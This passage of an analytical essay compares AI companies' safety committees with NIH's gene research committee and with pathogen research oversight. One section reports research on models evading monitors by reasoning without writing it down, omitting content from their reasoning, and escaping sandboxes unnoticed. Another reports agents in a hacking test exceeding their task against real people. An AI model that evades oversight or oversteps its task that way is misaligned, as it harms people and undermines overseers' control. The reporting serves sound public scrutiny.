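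- **The two formal delays:** OpenAI could identify the models, how long each delay lasted and what changed before release. It should also say whether managers had wanted to release the models sooner. A long delay that managers opposed would be strong evidence for the committee's defenders.
- **The July attack:** The company could give the date on which the SSC first heard about the message board, the suspicious activity on June 27 and the crash on July 4. If it heard about them before July 7, OpenAI should explain whether it agreed to resume the tests.
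- **Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra:** OpenAI could say whether the SSC voted on each model, what conditions it set, and whether it or the managers first proposed holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **The committee's rights:** The contract and board resolution that define its powers would show whether it can stop training and testing as well as releases.

Some of these documents may contain security details that OpenAI should not publish. But dates and votes would not help a hacker, and the two delays Kolter described are at least half a year old. OpenAI could also give those details confidentially to the attorneys general and publish a summary.

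The answers may come out first in court. The public knows about the two delays only because Musk sued OpenAI and OpenAI's lawyers called Kolter to testify. California's suit names the nonprofit as a defendant, so the state could ask the nonprofit's directors under oath what the SSC knew before July 7.

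## How far the gene committee's history applies to AI

The RAC worked under favorable conditions. It belonged to NIH, which funded much of the research, it reviewed other people's experiments, and it met in public. The hazards proved smaller than scientists had feared, and by the time NIH wanted to close the committee, the FDA could take over. Safety committees at AI companies lack most of these advantages, although one such committee has stronger rights on paper than the RAC had.

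**The RAC at three dates and two AI company bodies in 2026**

| Body | What must researchers or the company submit? | Who may refuse? | What does defiance cost? | Who can change or abolish the body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC, 1976 | Hazard estimates and safety plans, with grant applications | NIH, with the RAC advising on hard cases | NIH funding | NIH director |
| RAC, 1990 | Human gene transfer protocols | Local committees, the NIH director on the RAC's advice, and the FDA | Federal research funds for the whole institution | NIH director |
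| RAC, 2012 | The same protocols, before anyone enrolled | The FDA and local committees, but not the RAC | NIH funding for enrolling early; only a written reply for rejecting advice | NIH director |
| OpenAI's SSC | Safety test results before major releases | The SSC | A possible lawsuit by a state attorney general | The nonprofit's board, within limits set by agreements with two states |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of certain major actions, and some risk reports | The trust for those reports; otherwise the board, where it elects four of seven directors | Directors can lose their seats | Large majorities of stockholders, or the trust and stockholders together |

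The SSC has more formal power than the RAC had even in 1990. The RAC's vote was advice that the NIH director could reject, while the SSC can halt a release itself. But the RAC's weak legal position mattered less while researchers depended on NIH for money.

### Money the government can withhold

A scientist who wanted to keep working had to keep applying for grants, so NIH could use its bargaining power repeatedly, and it still does. Under the draft policy that would replace the Guidelines, each institution would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve a new promise every four years.

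AI companies get their money from customers and investors. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls this a key difference from the 1970s, when many of the scientists involved worked together across universities. The US government buys AI services and could gain some influence by making a working safety committee a condition of its contracts, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in other sales could probably afford to lose a government contract.

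The best substitute for a grant so far has been the consent OpenAI needed from California and Delaware to restructure, but OpenAI needed it only once. The two states can now sue to enforce the SSC's rights, which is slower and less certain than rejecting next year's grant application.

### Outside reviewers and open meetings

A university could not dismiss the RAC's members or cut their staff. The committee was less independent of NIH, which appointed its members, paid for the research and employed the team that carried out the first human gene transfer. Still, that team had to persuade the committee twice.

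Most of the SSC's members also sit on the board of the company they review. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more like the RAC's members, but they do not routinely review its models.

No statute required researchers to obey the RAC, but the law did make it hard for the committee to work in secret. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how such committees conduct their meetings and handle conflicts of interest, as Public Citizen explains. No comparable law covers a committee of a company's directors, and the public learned of the SSC's two formal delays only from testimony in a lawsuit.

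Public bodies can lose their openness too. The US health department closed many advisory committees in 2025, after ending only two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The article also reports that other federal science panels are becoming less open. Biology has become more open in one respect, because NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires local biosafety committees to post the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025 on a public website. An AI company could also publish its safety committee's minutes, with the security details blacked out.

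### Why the RAC could relax

The RAC could loosen its rules because its evidence stayed valid. The experts' findings at Falmouth in 1977 about the bacterial strain K-12 were still true ten years later. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and a test that shows one model to be harmless is weak evidence about the next, which may have new capabilities.

People also need to be able to see what a model is doing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models before their release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight might get worse. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than AISI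 had expected.

Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, and tries to stop that model before it does harm, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. This works less well if a model can plan something difficult without writing anything down.

AISI tested for this with math problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words.

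In another test, models were instructed to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

The 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. An even newer model, which AISI did not identify, managed 32 percent. The results show what models can do when told to, but they don't measure how often models would do it on their own. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网科技 reports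 that AISI saw no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

Some protections have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a safety committee would find it hard to interpret a fall in the number of incidents, which could mean either that models were behaving better or that monitors were missing more.

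The contrast with the 1970s is clearest in the worst-case tests. The mice in NIH's tumor virus experiment did not become infected, while OpenAI's tests confirmed that Astra could break into well-protected computer systems.

Forecasts are much weaker evidence, but some support the same conclusion. Taken literally, Paul Christiano's subjective estimates imply that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI would rise from 4 percent in the first year to about 6 percent in each of the next two.

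None of this proves that AI will cause a disaster. Biologists in 1974 were also alarmed before they had much data. But an AI company's safety committee would be wrong to plan for its work getting easier, as the RAC's did. The RAC mostly asked biologists to accept rules that were getting lighter, whereas an AI committee may have to ask for more tests, stronger security and longer delays as models improve, and managers would have to accept the rising costs.

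### Dangerous pathogens, where concern did not fall

Scientists' worries also persisted in one field of biology. In 2012 two research groups reported altering H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains that the experiments identified mutations that might let it do so.

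The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals in December 2011 to leave out details that might help someone copy the virus. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it supported publication. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year, much as biologists had in 1974.

But flu researchers could not reassure people the way the experts at Falmouth had. Nobody knew in 1974 whether bacteria with recombinant DNA would be dangerous, and tests could show that they were not. The flu researchers deliberately gave a dangerous virus a new ability, so their experiments created a hazard if they succeeded.

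In the fall of 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make flu viruses and the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more transmissible or more harmful. It replaced the pause in 2017 with a review by the health department of any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that could cause a pandemic. According to HHS, as the department is known, its review group considered only four projects:

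- Two flu projects had received funding before the 2014 pause, which diverted the money to safer work. NIH referred them in 2018, and the reviewers accepted them with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.
- The reviewers rejected the risky part of a project referred in 2019. NIH funded the rest.
- They also rejected the risky part of a project referred in 2024. It made up most of the proposal, and NIH funded none of it.

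These reviewers clearly influenced what NIH paid for. It is harder to tell why they reviewed so few cases. NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain dangerous germs and toxins, most of which probably did not meet the stricter definition. But the reviewers also depended on referrals from a committee at the NIH institute considering each project for funding. The RAC similarly saw few protocols after 2016 because it had to wait for others to send them.

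GAO also interviewed eight experts on this research. They split evenly over whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and seven agreed that it could be dangerous. GAO found no source that identified an outbreak definitively caused by such work, although one expert believed beyond a reasonable doubt that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. By 1983 the lack of any known accident had reassured most people about recombinant DNA, but a similar record is less reassuring for research in which one escaped virus could kill millions.

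This July, the United States Government (2026) replaced its policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society, such as by making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. A new review body will examine borderline proposals and normally advise the funding agency within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants declared exempt from the ban. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

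The new rules are much harsher than the RAC's, but they also depend on federal funding. The review body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and the government acknowledged in a footnote that it would need a new statute to restrict everyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a different policy. The nonprofit wants Congress to close that gap.

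In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban's broad categories could stop research the country needs to fight outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter regulation think the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). CITI Program, which trains researchers, noticed that one passage in the rules requires a local review group only at institutions whose federally funded work might be dangerous, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life sciences funding.

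The pathogen case suggests that voluntary review may not last if the danger persists. The government issued five policies in 14 years, and the latest replaces reviewers' weighing of risks and benefits with a flat ban. AI companies that want to keep case-by-case decisions therefore have a reason to make their committees work. But politicians who lose patience with those committees will need to pass a law, because they will have no grants to cut off.

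Oversight became more secretive as the research became more dangerous. The RAC debated gene therapy in front of reporters, whereas GAO found that health agencies told other officials about the risks they had found in pathogen projects but often did not tell the public. Some secrecy makes sense for a recipe that could start a pandemic or a method of breaking into computers, but it also makes a careful committee hard for outsiders to distinguish from an idle one.

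### Who could take over from company committees

The FDA was ready to take over gene therapy review from the RAC, but no American agency has a comparable role for AI.

Britain's AISI has much of the expertise, but it is a research organization, not a regulator. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. AISI, a public body, was thus no better than OpenAI at keeping its agents under control, though it quickly explained what it had changed.

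The European Union has gone furthest toward real regulation. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

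The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. However, an AI company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's permission to start a trial. An AI company's own committee may therefore still be the only body that can block a model before its release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine them at least $1 million a day if they released a model without doing so. The bill specifies what a company must submit, but it does not clearly allow the department to block a model that has completed the tests and done badly. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January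 2027.

Another proposal is for governments to license private evaluators and require every developer to use one. METR and other groups already examine OpenAI's models, but only with OpenAI's permission. A legal requirement would give them access that the company could not withdraw, and the government could cancel the license of an evaluator that missed obvious problems. The main danger is that companies would look for lenient evaluators if they chose and paid their own. The government could avoid this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

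Company committees would still have a use alongside a regulator. The RAC's advantage over the FDA was that it could discuss trials in public. A company's committee has a different advantage, since it can see a model months before a regulator does and ask questions while engineers can still change the design.

### What one committee can prove

The RAC is a weak basis for a theory of AI oversight. It was one committee in one country, and people still study it partly because it was famous, while committees that nobody listened to left fewer records. NIH's combination of money, prestige and scientific expertise was also unusual, and the RAC never faced a company whose whole business depended on the committee's next decision.

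Most recombinant DNA research was harmless, which is an even bigger problem for the comparison with AI. The RAC's laboratory rules may look wise only because there was little for them to prevent.

However, the RAC's history provides more than one piece of evidence, because NIH changed the committee's powers several times over 45 years while many of the people and institutions stayed the same. This allows comparisons that would be difficult between unrelated bodies. For example, gene therapy researchers were already failing to report serious adverse events while the RAC could still refuse their trials. So the power to refuse trials did not by itself get the committee the information it needed, and there is no obvious reason why it would at an AI company.

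Other cases help show which parts of the RAC's history were peculiar to it. DeepMind ended its health reviewers' panel, Google dissolved its AI council, and NIH closed the RAC's successor. These bodies had little in common except that whoever created them could shut them down, so that weakness probably applies to AI too. There is much narrower support for expecting rules to loosen as scientists learn more. It comes from recombinant DNA, where Britain relaxed its rules at about the same pace as the United States, while the rules for research on dangerous pathogens became stricter.
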